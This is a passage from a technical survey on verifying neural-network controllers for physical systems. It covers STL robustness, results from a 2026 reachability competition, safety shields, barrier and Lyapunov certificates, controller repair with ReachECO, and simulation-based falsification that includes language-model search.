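min(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

For the margins 5 and −12, this gives ½(0 − 7 − 17 − 0) = −12. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum. To evaluate "always" over a long window, the network takes the minimum of each pair of values, then of each pair of results, and so on until one value remains. A hundred values need only seven rounds. The formula network needs no training because the formula fixes all its weights.

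Hashemi and colleagues then chained copies of the controller and the plant, one for each time step, and attached the formula network to the end. This forms one large network that takes a starting state and outputs the robustness value of the run from that state. The verifier computes the range of outputs over the starting set. If the lowest output is above zero, every run satisfies the rule.

In one test, a controller had to bring a plant with two state variables into a target region between steps 75 and 100 while avoiding two other regions. An exact verifier proved in 1,167 seconds that the controller met this rule, with robustness values between 0.0150 and 0.0161. An approximate verifier took 35 seconds, but its range of −0.0319 to 0.0256 was about fifty times as wide and included negative values, so it could not prove the rule. In a cruise-control test, a car that got too close had to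 restore its distance within three steps. The lowest true robustness value was about 15.9, a large enough margin for the approximate verifier to complete the proof in 24 seconds, compared with 260 for the exact one.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested how proof time grows with the formula. Proving that an object visits two regions in the right time windows took 78 seconds, compared with 1,955 seconds for three regions and 2,369 for four. When they moved the window for the last region one step later, the verifier rejected the rule, with a lowest value of −0.33.

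The exact method requires a plant that is linear or a ReLU network. For most of their tests, Hashemi and colleagues therefore generated a million or more transitions from the physical equations and trained a network to reproduce them. The proof applies to this network, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two. That difference matters when the margin is only 0.015. The rules also apply only at the sampled instants, so the proof does not rule out violations between samples.

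Networks with smooth units were checked by sampling. Suppose the robustness value provably changes by at most 2 for each unit the starting state moves. If the value is at least 0.3 at every corner of a small box, it cannot reach zero within 0.15 of a corner, so a box with a diagonal shorter than 0.15 passes. Larger boxes must be divided. One test began with four squares, none of which passed. After a second cut, 8 of 16 passed, and after a third, all the remaining pieces did. The whole test took 90 seconds. For plants described by general non-linear differential equations, the bounds on the rate of change were too loose to give a result.

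### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition for neural network control systems shows what such tools can now handle. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues set 12 problems with 2 to 12 state variables and ran all the tools on the same server. The networks had at most five hidden layers and at most a thousand neurons. The number of control steps varied more widely, as the selected results show.

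| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | verified, 3 s | verified, 3 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | verified, 8 s | verified, 11 s | verified, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | falsified, 7 s | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 2 s |
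| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | verified for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |

CORA attempted 23 instances of the 12 problems. It verified 14, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. These totals depend on how the organisers divided the problems into instances. The system that advises pilots to climb or descend accounts for 8 of the instances, including 5 of the 7 falsified ones.

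They also include a proof that covers less than the organisers asked for. On the cart-pole problem, where a moving cart balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 per cent of its length. The smaller set has 0.4⁴ of the original volume, or about 2.6 per cent. JuliaReach had to shrink the set much more on the quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its proof covers a hundredth of the range in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume, so the table lists the full problem as unknown.

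Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-pole is hard because its controller acts 50 times a second. Each action requires another pass through the network and the plant, and the enclosing set can grow on each pass. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables but takes a tenth as many control steps.

The docking problem, which no tool has solved in full, has only four state variables, simple equations of motion and 40 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues put the difficulty down to the rule, which ties the spacecraft's permitted speed to its distance from the target:

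speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The rule also leaves little margin at the start. At the nearest corner of the starting region, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so an enclosing set that overstates this speed by 2 per cent crosses the limit. JuliaReach's proof for half the range of velocities has a much larger initial margin, since its fastest starting speed is about 0.198.

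The double pendulum comes with two controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust", which face different requirements. The less robust one must keep both angles and both angular speeds between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The more robust one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. In both cases all four quantities start between 1.0 and 1.3, so the less robust controller starts at least 0.7 below its upper limit, while the more robust one may start only 0.2 below. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both verified the less robust controller and falsified the more robust one. These results do not show which controller is safer, because the competition did not test either one against the other's requirement.

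The organisers reused the 12 problems from 2025, and the tools verified and falsified almost the same instances as before. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut the time for its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Larger controllers remain a problem. Manganaris and colleagues note that many tools handle only fairly shallow networks with piecewise-linear units, while the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to verify.

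### The cost of checking every update

The table uses the competition's timings to estimate how long it would take to repeat a proof throughout training. It assumes 10,000 updates, each followed by a check that takes as long as the check of the finished controller.

| Problem and tool | One check | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, JuliaReach | 0.49 s | 1.4 hours |
| Cruise control, CORA | 3.2 s | 8.8 hours |
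| Quadrotor, CORA | 33 s | about 4 days |
| Double pendulum, CROWN-Reach | 67 s | about 8 days |
| Double pendulum, JuliaReach | 825 s | about 95 days |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | 3,466 s | about 401 days |

Checking every update is therefore practical for the smallest problems. For the quadrotor, it depends on the tool. No tool is best on every problem. CORA is a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not verify the double pendulum. Checking every update is far from practical for the racing car, because one controller takes 115 hours of processor time and 10,000 checks would take about 130 years.

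The actual time could be longer or shorter. Half-trained controllers often break the rule so obviously that a few simulated runs would reveal the violation in seconds. Others might satisfy the rule by such a small margin that the proof takes much longer or fails.

The effort of verification matters most for a controller that keeps learning during use, because every update changes the system people rely on.

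### What lies outside a proof

The cruise-control proof covers a car travelling at about 30 metres per second, roughly 80 to 100 metres behind another that suddenly starts to brake. It shows that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. Both cars are still moving when the proof ends, and the car in front is travelling at more than 20 metres per second, according to the problem's equations. The proof does not cover cars that start closer together or a car in front that brakes harder.

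A proof covers more if it allows a longer horizon, a larger starting set or more uncertainty about the plant, but each of these makes the enclosing sets grow. The unicycle problem includes an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run. The results table lists the instance as "verified" without mentioning this restriction.

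Computation cannot show that the equations fit the machine. Ivanov and colleagues call the difference between modelled and real performance the sim2real gap. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares modelled and real scans from their racing car at the same position in a right-hand bend, and the LiDAR reflections show up as gaps in the wall. A proof that allowed for such reflections would have to cover a much larger set of readings, and a controller that is safe with clean readings might not be safe with all of those.

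These tools can help engineers even when a proof would mean little, because a falsified result comes with a concrete run that breaks the rule. For the airplane, JuliaReach started every variable at the top of its range, and the simulated aircraft drifted past its sideways limit within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. An engineer can replay that run in a more detailed simulator, look for the cause, or decide that no real flight would begin in such a state. CORA and JuliaReach also enclose the violating run in a computed set, which rules out rounding errors in the simulation as the cause of the violation.

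A run that violates a specification shows a violation only in the model that produced it. For the single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the controller under the assumption that it holds each output for 0.05 seconds. immrax can only analyse a controller that responds continuously, and under that assumption it found a run that enters the permitted range too late. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops. Digital controllers normally hold their output between updates, so here the three proofs describe a real machine better than the counterexample does.

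## Keeping or restoring a proof while the controller changes

Few proofs can be repeated after every update, so some researchers prove properties of a component that training doesn't change. Others restrict the weights so that the controller stays within a family already proved safe, train the network to be quick to verify later, or repair it after a proof fails.

Kresse and colleagues use a cruise-control task that is simple enough to follow by hand. A car approaches another that drives at constant speed. The state is the gap between them and the closing speed, and every 0.1 seconds the controller chooses an acceleration of up to 100 metres per second squared in either direction. That limit is about ten times a real car's maximum braking, so the distances are unrealistically short. Full braking from a closing speed of v metres per second uses up v²/200 metres of the gap, which is 2 metres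 at 20 metres per second.

### Shields

Suppose the gap is 3 metres and the closing speed is 20 metres per second. If the controller does nothing for one step, the gap shrinks to 1 metre. The cars have not touched, but a crash is now certain, because stopping takes 2 metres. If the controller brakes fully instead, the gap after one step is 1.5 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second. After a second step, the car has stopped closing and the gap is 1 metre.

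A shield is a separate program that checks every action before the plant carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. It needs the losing set, which is the set of states from which no choice of actions can prevent a violation. Checking only for a collision in the next step would not be enough here, since doing nothing passes that check. For this car, the losing set consists of the states in which the gap is no larger than v²/200. The shield replaces any action that would take the car into the losing set with full braking.

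The safety proof then only has to show that full braking never takes the car from outside the losing set into it. The proof depends on the shield and not on the network, so the guarantee holds before training starts and after every update. Even a network with random weights could not cause a crash in the model. But the guarantee covers only safety. If the network always accelerates, the shield will keep applying the brakes, and the car will stay safe without doing anything useful.

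Finding the losing set is the hard part, because computing it exactly is undecidable for general hybrid systems, as is reachability. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, describe the usual workaround, a trusted backup policy that takes over near the unsafe states. Kresse and colleagues mention two refinements. Maderbacher and colleagues (2025) let the high-performance controller act only in a region from which recovery is certified, and Corsi and colleagues (2024) use verification beforehand to find the regions where the shield has to be active. The shield must still run for as long as the machine does, and its proof depends on the plant model and the sensors, so a shield on the racing car would not brake for a wall that the LiDAR had missed.

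### Projecting the weights onto a safe family

An older method builds the safety rule into the network, so it needs no shield at run time. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its action in each region of the state space is Kx + b for some matrix K and vector b. They divide the state space into cells and the possible values of K and b into blocks. For each cell and block, a reachability tool computes where the plant could be one step later under any controller from that block.

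The example has three cells and two blocks of controllers. From the first cell, controllers in the second block can hit an obstacle, so the method permits only the first block there. In the second cell, it permits both. In the third, both blocks can lead to the obstacle, so the guarantee excludes runs that start there. During training, a projection adjusts the weights whenever necessary to keep the network's linear pieces within the permitted blocks.

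Here the proof is completed before training and applies to every permitted controller, so it holds for any projected network. But it covers only the safety rule. Projection cannot ensure that the controller reaches a goal in time, because that depends on how well training goes, so Sun and Shoukry verify this separately after training. They train a small network for each cell or group of cells, so if verification fails, only some of these networks may need retraining.

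Finding the family can require a lot of computation. With four state variables and two controls, K and b contain ten numbers, and dividing each number's range into only three parts gives 59,049 blocks to check in every cell. Coarser blocks reduce the computation, but they also rule out good controllers that share a block with bad ones.

### Penalising large reachable sets

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute reachable sets during training instead of beforehand. At every iteration, they use CROWN to compute a box around all possible states at each time step. Training minimises a loss that depends on how far these boxes are from the goal, how much they overlap obstacles, how large they are and how much they still move late in the run. CROWN's bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights, so the training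 algorithm can calculate which weight changes would shrink or shift the boxes.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested this on a unicycle model that had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. A controller with one linear formula reached the goal and avoided both obstacles in simulation, but its boxes overlapped one of them, so a proof would have needed a tool that takes more computation. The boxes for a network with three small hidden layers stayed clear of both obstacles for all 24 steps.

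They also trained two networks, one with a heavier penalty on box size in its loss. The simulated runs looked almost identical, but the network with the heavier penalty had much tighter boxes, which made it easier to analyse.

Penalising late movement led to a proof without a time limit. The box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the vehicle can never leave the step 22 box once it is there. But that box is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is 1 unit wide, so the proof doesn't show that the vehicle stays at the goal.

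None of these terms forces the controller to meet the requirement, because the loss is a sum. Suppose the loss includes 10 for each unit of overlap with an obstacle and 1 for each unit of distance from the goal. An update that brings the boxes 3 units closer to the goal but increases the overlap by 0.2 units lowers the loss by 1, so training will favour it. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that soft penalties may produce controllers that break the specification.

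If the boxes in some iteration avoid every obstacle, they prove that iteration's controller safe. But another update then changes the controller, so the final version needs its own check.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses a training penalty that depends only on the total width of the enclosing sets. The penalty includes no safety rule, so it favours small sets wherever they lie. On a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, it made the sets much tighter but tracking or prediction slightly worse. The gain shrinks over long periods. On quadrotor runs up to five times as long, 42 per cent of the enclosing sets for the trained controller grew without limit, and splitting the starting set reduced this only to 24 per cent.

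Shen and Chou also use the reachable sets to choose among plans while the robot is running. The planner penalizes a plan whose reachable set violates a safety constraint, but can still choose it if the alternatives score worse overall. When the plant model is itself a trained network, the guarantees again apply only to that model.

The 2026 competition run by Sasaki and colleagues includes a problem designed to measure how much set-based training helps a verifier. This kind of training updates a network's weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. In the problem, a simulated robot with four state variables has 6 seconds to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The problem compares two controller networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training.

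| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s | verified, 22 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | verified, 8 s |
| immrax | no result listed | verified, 33 s |

CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both controllers, so the ordinary one also meets the requirement. Set-based training reduced the computation needed for the proof. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. The speedup varied greatly by tool, with CORA running about 180 times faster and CROWN-Reach 6 times faster. Checking 10,000 updates with CORA would take about 6 hours at the speed measured on the set-trained controller and 48 days at the speed measured on the ordinary one. These figures come from one pair of networks on one small problem. The immrax proof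 again assumes continuous control.

### Learning a certificate with the controller

A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies a few conditions at every relevant state. Together, these conditions imply that the requirement holds for all time, so a certificate avoids the growth of enclosing sets over time.

For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B. Yu and colleagues give three conditions:

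- B is zero or more at every starting state.
- B is negative at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or more, its rate of change along the run is at least −B.

The last condition allows B to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It implies that B(t) ≥ B(0)e⁻ᵗ, so B never becomes negative if B(0) ≥ 0, and no run can reach an unsafe state.

In the cruise-control task, B can be the gap that would remain after full braking, gap − v²/200, except in the borderline case where the cars just touch at zero speed. With a gap of 3 metres and a closing speed of 20, B is 1. Full braking keeps B constant, so it satisfies the last condition. If the controller does nothing, B falls by 20 per second, much faster than the permitted rate of 1, so the condition fails while the car can still stop.

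To prove that the plant approaches a goal, one uses a Lyapunov function. This function is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it always decreases as the plant runs, until the plant reaches the goal.

Finding such functions by hand is difficult for complicated plants, so researchers train one network as the controller and another as the certificate. The loss adds up violations of the conditions at the states explored in training. Yu and colleagues stress that this only guides training towards a correct pair, since the conditions may fail at states in between. When the plant's equations are known, a verifier can check the conditions everywhere, but there is no guarantee until that check succeeds.

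If the check fails, the verifier may return a state that violates a condition. The developers can add this counterexample to the training data and retrain both networks. Chaudhury and colleagues object that it is unclear which states to add and how many. Kresse and colleagues warn that this loop of checking and retraining may never finish. Retraining can also break the conditions at states that satisfied them before, so the developers have to repeat the whole check.

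Nobody can check the conditions everywhere without the plant's equations, so Yu and colleagues check them along observed runs, estimating B's rate of change from two successive readings. This can reveal problems before the machine reaches an unsafe state, which a monitor that only detects violations cannot do. It can also reveal problems with a requirement to eventually reach a goal, which no finite run can violate.

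The time between readings can determine whether the monitor detects a problem early enough to prevent a crash. If the car does nothing at 3 metres and the next reading comes 0.1 seconds later, the monitor detects the problem at a gap of 1 metre, when a crash is already certain. With readings every 0.01 seconds, it detects the problem at 2.8 metres, and the car can still stop. A second monitor estimates how much time remains before a violation and warns when that time falls below a threshold.

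The warnings supply new training data for both networks, and the loop stops when the monitor finds no more violations. The method raised the share of safe runs on two control tasks. It doesn't give a proof, and Yu and colleagues state that guaranteeing correctness is impossible in this setting without further assumptions about the plant.

### Testing the finished candidate

Penalties and jointly learned certificates both leave the proof to a separate test. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) state this explicitly in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, where training only supplies candidates and the guarantee comes from a test that doesn't depend on the training method.

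Their controllers are networks whose hidden units can form loops. The hidden values η must satisfy

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b)

where y is the measurement, φ is a function such as a ReLU, and W, U and b contain trained weights. This equation may have no solution or several. With a single hidden unit, for example, it has the form η = ReLU(wη + c). If w is 2 and c is 1, no value of η satisfies it. If w is 2 and c is −1, both 0 and 1 do. In either case the equation doesn't determine what the controller should do.

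Calafiore and El Ghaoui prevent this by projecting W after every update so that the absolute values in each row add up to less than 1, which ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. Like Sun and Shoukry's projection, this one gives a guarantee that holds throughout training, but a much weaker one. It guarantees only that the controller always produces a definite action, which could still be a bad one.

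After training, a solver searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. With the weights fixed, this problem is convex, so standard solvers handle it reliably. Searching for the weights and the function together is not convex, so training and the search are separate stages. If the solver finds no such function, the developers can retrain with a penalty based on the failed test, change the network, or start again from a linear controller that passes.

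The test can reject a good controller because it uses only general properties of φ, such as that a ReLU's output lies between zero and its input. It also assumes a linear plant. Limits on the controls can make it impossible to stabilise a plant from every starting state. For example, if the plant follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + uₜ, u must stay between −1 and 1, and x starts at 2.1, even the strongest push towards zero leaves x at 2.15, and it keeps growing. Any certificate for this plant must therefore be restricted to a region and include a proof that the controls stay within their limits there. Calafiore and El Ghaoui write that if a controller has passed no such test, the result "should be described as simulation evidence rather than as a certificate".

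### Going back from a failed proof

Retraining a finished controller on the failures found in verification may fix them but can add new ones, because each weight in a network affects the controller's actions in many states. An update that makes the car brake harder at 3 metres may also change what it does at 30. A car that acts differently early in a run can then reach states it never visited before.

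Kresse and colleagues measured how far such changes spread in the cruise-control task. They fine-tuned controllers on failing states and mixed in 100,000 safe examples to preserve the old behaviour. The controllers eventually passed verification, but their actions had changed in 97 per cent of states for one type of network and 48 per cent for another. For the first type, the average change was 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1.

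ReachECO requires a controller that takes one fixed action throughout each cell of a grid over the state space. An ordinary ReLU network does not do this, so ReachECO uses differentiable weightless controllers instead. Developers can train these much like other networks, but they run as digital circuits made of small lookup tables. In the cruise-control task, 81 thresholds for each of the two state variables produce 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. A patch stores corrections for certain cells and leaves the controller unchanged in all the others.

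The method also needs a model of the plant from which it can compute reliable enclosing sets. It then works as follows.

1. It computes boxes that enclose all reachable states, step by step, until one of them leads into the unsafe set.
2. It tries other actions in the failing box. If one of them avoids the unsafe set, that action becomes a candidate repair.
3. If no action works, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for an action that allows two safe steps. It continues backwards in this way, requiring one more safe step each time.
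4. Once it has a remedy for every failure, a solver looks for a single action per cell that satisfies all the remedies together, preferring small changes. If two remedies need different actions in the same cell, the method usually goes back further.
5. It applies the changes and recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest step they affect.

In the car example, the controller does nothing at a gap of 3 metres, and the proof fails a step later at 1 metre, where even full braking leads to a crash. ReachECO therefore goes back to the 3-metre state, finds that full braking works there, and changes the action in the cell containing that state. It can also record the 1-metre state as losing so that later searches avoid it. Since an action may lead to several boxes, the method must find a safe continuation from each.

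If the repair succeeds, the method produces a proof about the patched controller, either for a fixed number of steps or for all time. Otherwise it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues proved that the method always stops if the grid, the list of actions and the time limit are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. They also proved that an exhaustive version finds a repair if any controller on the same grid can pass the tool's test.

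An exhaustive search is rarely practical. With 11 possible actions at each of 11 steps, there are about 285 billion action sequences. For gaps of up to 100 metres, ReachECO needed to search at least 11 steps ahead. Kresse and colleagues therefore either gave it the exact losing set, so that it had to look only one step ahead, or restricted it to full braking.

### What the repairs achieved

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for the cruise-control task. Before repair, the controllers crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time from about 96 per cent of the safe starting states in which the cars are less than 100 metres apart and getting closer. When given the exact losing set, ReachECO took about 2 seconds per controller and changed the action in 8 per cent of states. When given only the unsafe set, with full braking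 as the remedy, it took 19 seconds and changed the action in 13 per cent.

The repairs that used the exact losing set raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The reward gives up to 10 points per step for gentle driving and subtracts 2,000 for a crash, so removing the crashes gained more reward than the extra braking lost. In this task, the reward and the safety requirement largely favor the same behavior.

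Kresse and colleagues compared this with STLGym, a tool by Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022) that uses STL robustness values as rewards. They fine-tuned a controller in five runs of 200,000 steps each, rewarding it at every step in proportion to the smallest gap so far. Training was unstable, and in some runs the original reward fell substantially. They tested each run at ten checkpoints in simulation, and at every one the controller still crashed from some starting states near the edge of the losing set, so they did not attempt a proof.

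The comparison is imperfect because STLGym started from a different type of network, which crashed in about 13 per cent of runs, and learned only from simulated experience, while ReachECO used the plant's equations. The result shows that this amount of fine-tuning was not enough, but a longer run or a different reward might have done better.

Another alternative, REASSURE, adds small correcting networks to a ReLU controller. It changed the action in only 1.2 per cent of states, although the controller it started from was already safer than most of the others. But the patches left the network in a form the verifier could not handle, so Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had worked.

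They also tested ReachECO on spacecraft docking, using the speed limit from the competition problem that no tool has solved in full. They trained three controllers of their own and verified all of them from a larger starting region up to the moment of docking, which took more than 850 steps instead of the competition's 40. This does not solve the competition problem, which concerns a different controller. Before the repair, one of the three broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO repaired it in about an hour by changing 3,309 of nearly 700 million cells.

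Another docking controller passed without changes, although 4.4 per cent of its simulated runs starting 130 metres from the target broke the speed limit. All of these failures began outside the region that the proof covers.

The last test, Car2D, is a modified version of the competition's navigation problem with two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, yet the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. The simulations may have missed a rare fault in these cells, or the enclosing sets may have been too loose and the original controller was already safe. Kresse and colleagues leave both explanations open. The patched controller has a proof in either case, but the repair is not evidence that the original was dangerous.

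The cruise-control task has two state variables, and the other two tasks have four each. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional plants as the most important remaining challenge, because both the proof and the search for repairs become harder. ReachECO handles only the cells that the enclosing sets reach, but in high dimensions even a fairly small box can overlap an enormous number of cells.

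## Searching for violations in simulation and estimating how often they occur

When developers can't prove that a controller meets a requirement, they can often still test it in a simulator. They can search for a run that violates the requirement, or run the controller many times under random conditions and count the violations.

### Minimising the robustness value

Falsification is the search for one run that violates the specification. A run depends on its starting state x₀ and on an input signal u, which covers outside influences such as a driver's use of the pedals. If M(x₀, u) is the simulated trace and ρ is its robustness value for the formula φ, the task is to

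minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all permitted x₀ and u

and to stop as soon as ρ drops below zero. A plain pass or fail would leave the search to guess, but the robustness value shows which of two passing runs came closer to failing.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) follows one search on a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and the inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) over 50 seconds. The requirement AT1 is that the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness value is 120 minus the top speed in that period. To keep the search manageable, the tool chooses only ten numbers for each candidate, the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three, and the simulator joins these points with smooth curves.

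1. The search proposes full throttle at the first three moments, none afterwards, and no braking.
2. The simulator runs the car for 50 seconds.
3. A monitor finds the top speed in the first 20 seconds. It is 119.6, so the robustness value is about 0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the rule no longer applies then.
4. The search adds the candidate and its value to its history and proposes another, full throttle throughout.
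5. The speed now reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness value is about −0.2, and the search stops.

The first candidate failed because its third moment came at 16.7 seconds, so the throttle was already closing as the car approached the 20-second mark. Even full throttle breaks the limit by only 0.2, so very few inputs violate the rule.

### Choosing the next simulation

Random sampling ignores the results of earlier runs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers the falsification part of the yearly competition, in which ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each found no violation of AT1. A rough calculation shows why: if six of a candidate's ten numbers must each fall in the best tenth of their range, only one random candidate in a million will violate AT1.

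Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and a margin of uncertainty for every untried input. They next simulated the input for which the prediction minus a multiple of the uncertainty was lowest, so the search tried both inputs that looked dangerous and inputs whose outcomes were uncertain.

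Gaussian processes suit smooth functions, but the min and max operations in a robustness value create kinks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fitted one model to each basic quantity in the formula and combined the predictions using the min and max rules. On a toy problem, this method found the minimum in about 5 steps in all 15 trials. A single model of the combined value needed more than 35 steps and failed to find the minimum in 5 of the trials.

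They also tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One steered a robot arm towards a target while six quantities, such as the target's position, varied. With 200 simulations per search, using separate models found the most violations, and random sampling found none in three of ten searches. In another task, where a car had to climb a hill, using a single model did worse than random sampling for one of the two controllers, since a search guided by a badly fitting model can be worse than an unguided one.

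Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, mapped where a controller does well and badly. They began with 50 evenly spread simulations and added up to 200 more, each at a point where the map's predictions were uncertain or had been poor. One controller had learned to knock a puck across a table so that it stopped at a target. They lowered the table's friction from 0.1 to 0.06 and mapped the results for different targets. As expected, the controller failed at the far side, where the puck slid off. It also failed in one corner on the near side, where the arm overshot and could not get behind the puck in time to correct the shot. A search that stops at its first violation could easily have missed that corner.

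Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to propose candidates. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten candidates with their robustness values. It also includes the output at several moments and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. For the near miss on AT1, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The first proposal from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a small model from 2025, broke the AT1 rule in all ten searches, so this feedback was unnecessary there.

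The table compares it with FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 competition on nearly every requirement. FReaK fits a linear model to the runs so far and uses reachability analysis on that model to pick the next input. Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten and the average number of simulations they took.

| Requirement | FReaK | gpt-5-mini | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
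| Speed at most 120 for 20 s (AT1) | 10, 4.8 | 10, 1.0 | 0 |
| Speed limit that applies if engine speed stays low (AT6b) | 10, 6.2 | 10, 4.7 | 10, 251.3 |
| First gear holds for 2.5 s once selected (AT51) | 10, 8.7 | 0 | 1, 923 |
| Five cars in a row keep their distance (CCx) | 10, 110.5 | 10, 9.0 | 7, 338.1 |
| Levitating magnet settles after a change (NN) | 10, 2.0 | 1, 97 | 10, 38.6 |
| Steam condenser holds its pressure (SC) | 10, 45.1 | 0 | 0 |

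The language model ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. Its searches stopped after 100 simulations, while the other tools had 1,500, so its success rates may be too low. The smaller limit does not explain its result on the magnet problem, where random sampling needed only 39 simulations on average. On the gear rules, the robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, so it rarely shows which of two candidates is better. The model also took about 82 seconds per proposal on the transmission problems, which is worthwhile only when simulations are slow or resource-intensive.

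Much of the advantage seems to come from knowing what the inputs mean. Without names or a formula, the smaller gpt-5-nano needed 25 simulations on average to break AT1 and failed in one search of ten. With them, it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded. But on one of the rules for the row of cars, its successes fell from ten to five when it had the same information.

Another possible reason is that language models favour regular or extreme inputs, which random sampling almost never produces. Given no names or formula, gpt-5-nano broke another of the magnet's rules on its first attempt in every search, while random sampling never broke it. The competition results for AT1 also fit this explanation. ATheNA, a tool whose developers had set it to favour high throttle and low braking, found no violation in any of its ten searches. FalCAuN, which tries only the throttle values 0, 50 and 100,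 reported one in all ten.

Khandait and colleagues name no overall winner for 2026. The new language-model entry, GLLMPro, violated the AT1 requirement in its first simulation every time. For the requirement that fourth gear must hold once selected, it needed 161 simulations on average to find a violation, compared with 48 for random sampling.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search may mean that there is no violation, that violations are rare, or that the search did not include the right kind of input. The rule about first gear illustrates the last possibility. Random sampling found a violation in one of ten searches when the inputs had to change smoothly between widely spaced points. For the same car and rule, it found one in all ten searches, after about 20 simulations on average, when the competition allowed sudden changes every five seconds.

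Samples can prove that a requirement holds if there is a known limit on how fast the robustness value can change, as in the sampling check that Hashemi and colleagues used. The proof depends on that limit being correct. Suppose there is one input, and simulations at intervals of 0.2 all give a robustness value of at least 0.4. If the value changes by at most 3 per unit of input, it stays at 0.1 or more between the samples, so no input in that range violates the requirement. If it can change by 5 per unit, it could fall to −0.1 between two samples, and the same simulations would not prove the requirement.

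Hashemi and colleagues could compute the limit because they had the network's weights and a model of the plant. With a black-box simulator, the tester has to assume a limit. Estimating it from the samples doesn't help much, because the robustness value may change fastest between them. For some tasks no limit exists. Innes and Ramamoorthy had a robot carry cubes of different weights, and the robustness value jumped at several weights because the cube began to slip from the gripper at a different stage. The number of simulations needed to cover the input space also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each simulation clears a fifth of every input's range, one input needs 5 simulations and ten inputs need 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

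Ghosh and colleagues proved a version of this result for their search. They assume that each quantity in the formula belongs to a certain family of smooth functions and that its norm, a measure of how large and how wiggly it is, has a known upper bound. If the most pessimistic prediction is positive for every input, the controller meets the requirement everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen in advance. This probability accounts for noise in the simulations but not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

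The tool Part-X uses Gaussian processes to estimate the share of possible inputs that violate a requirement, with 95 per cent confidence limits. Its results show how much such estimates can depend on the model. For one rule about the row of cars, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper limit of zero, while two other tools each found violations in eight of ten searches. The true share might be tiny, so these results do not clearly contradict each other.

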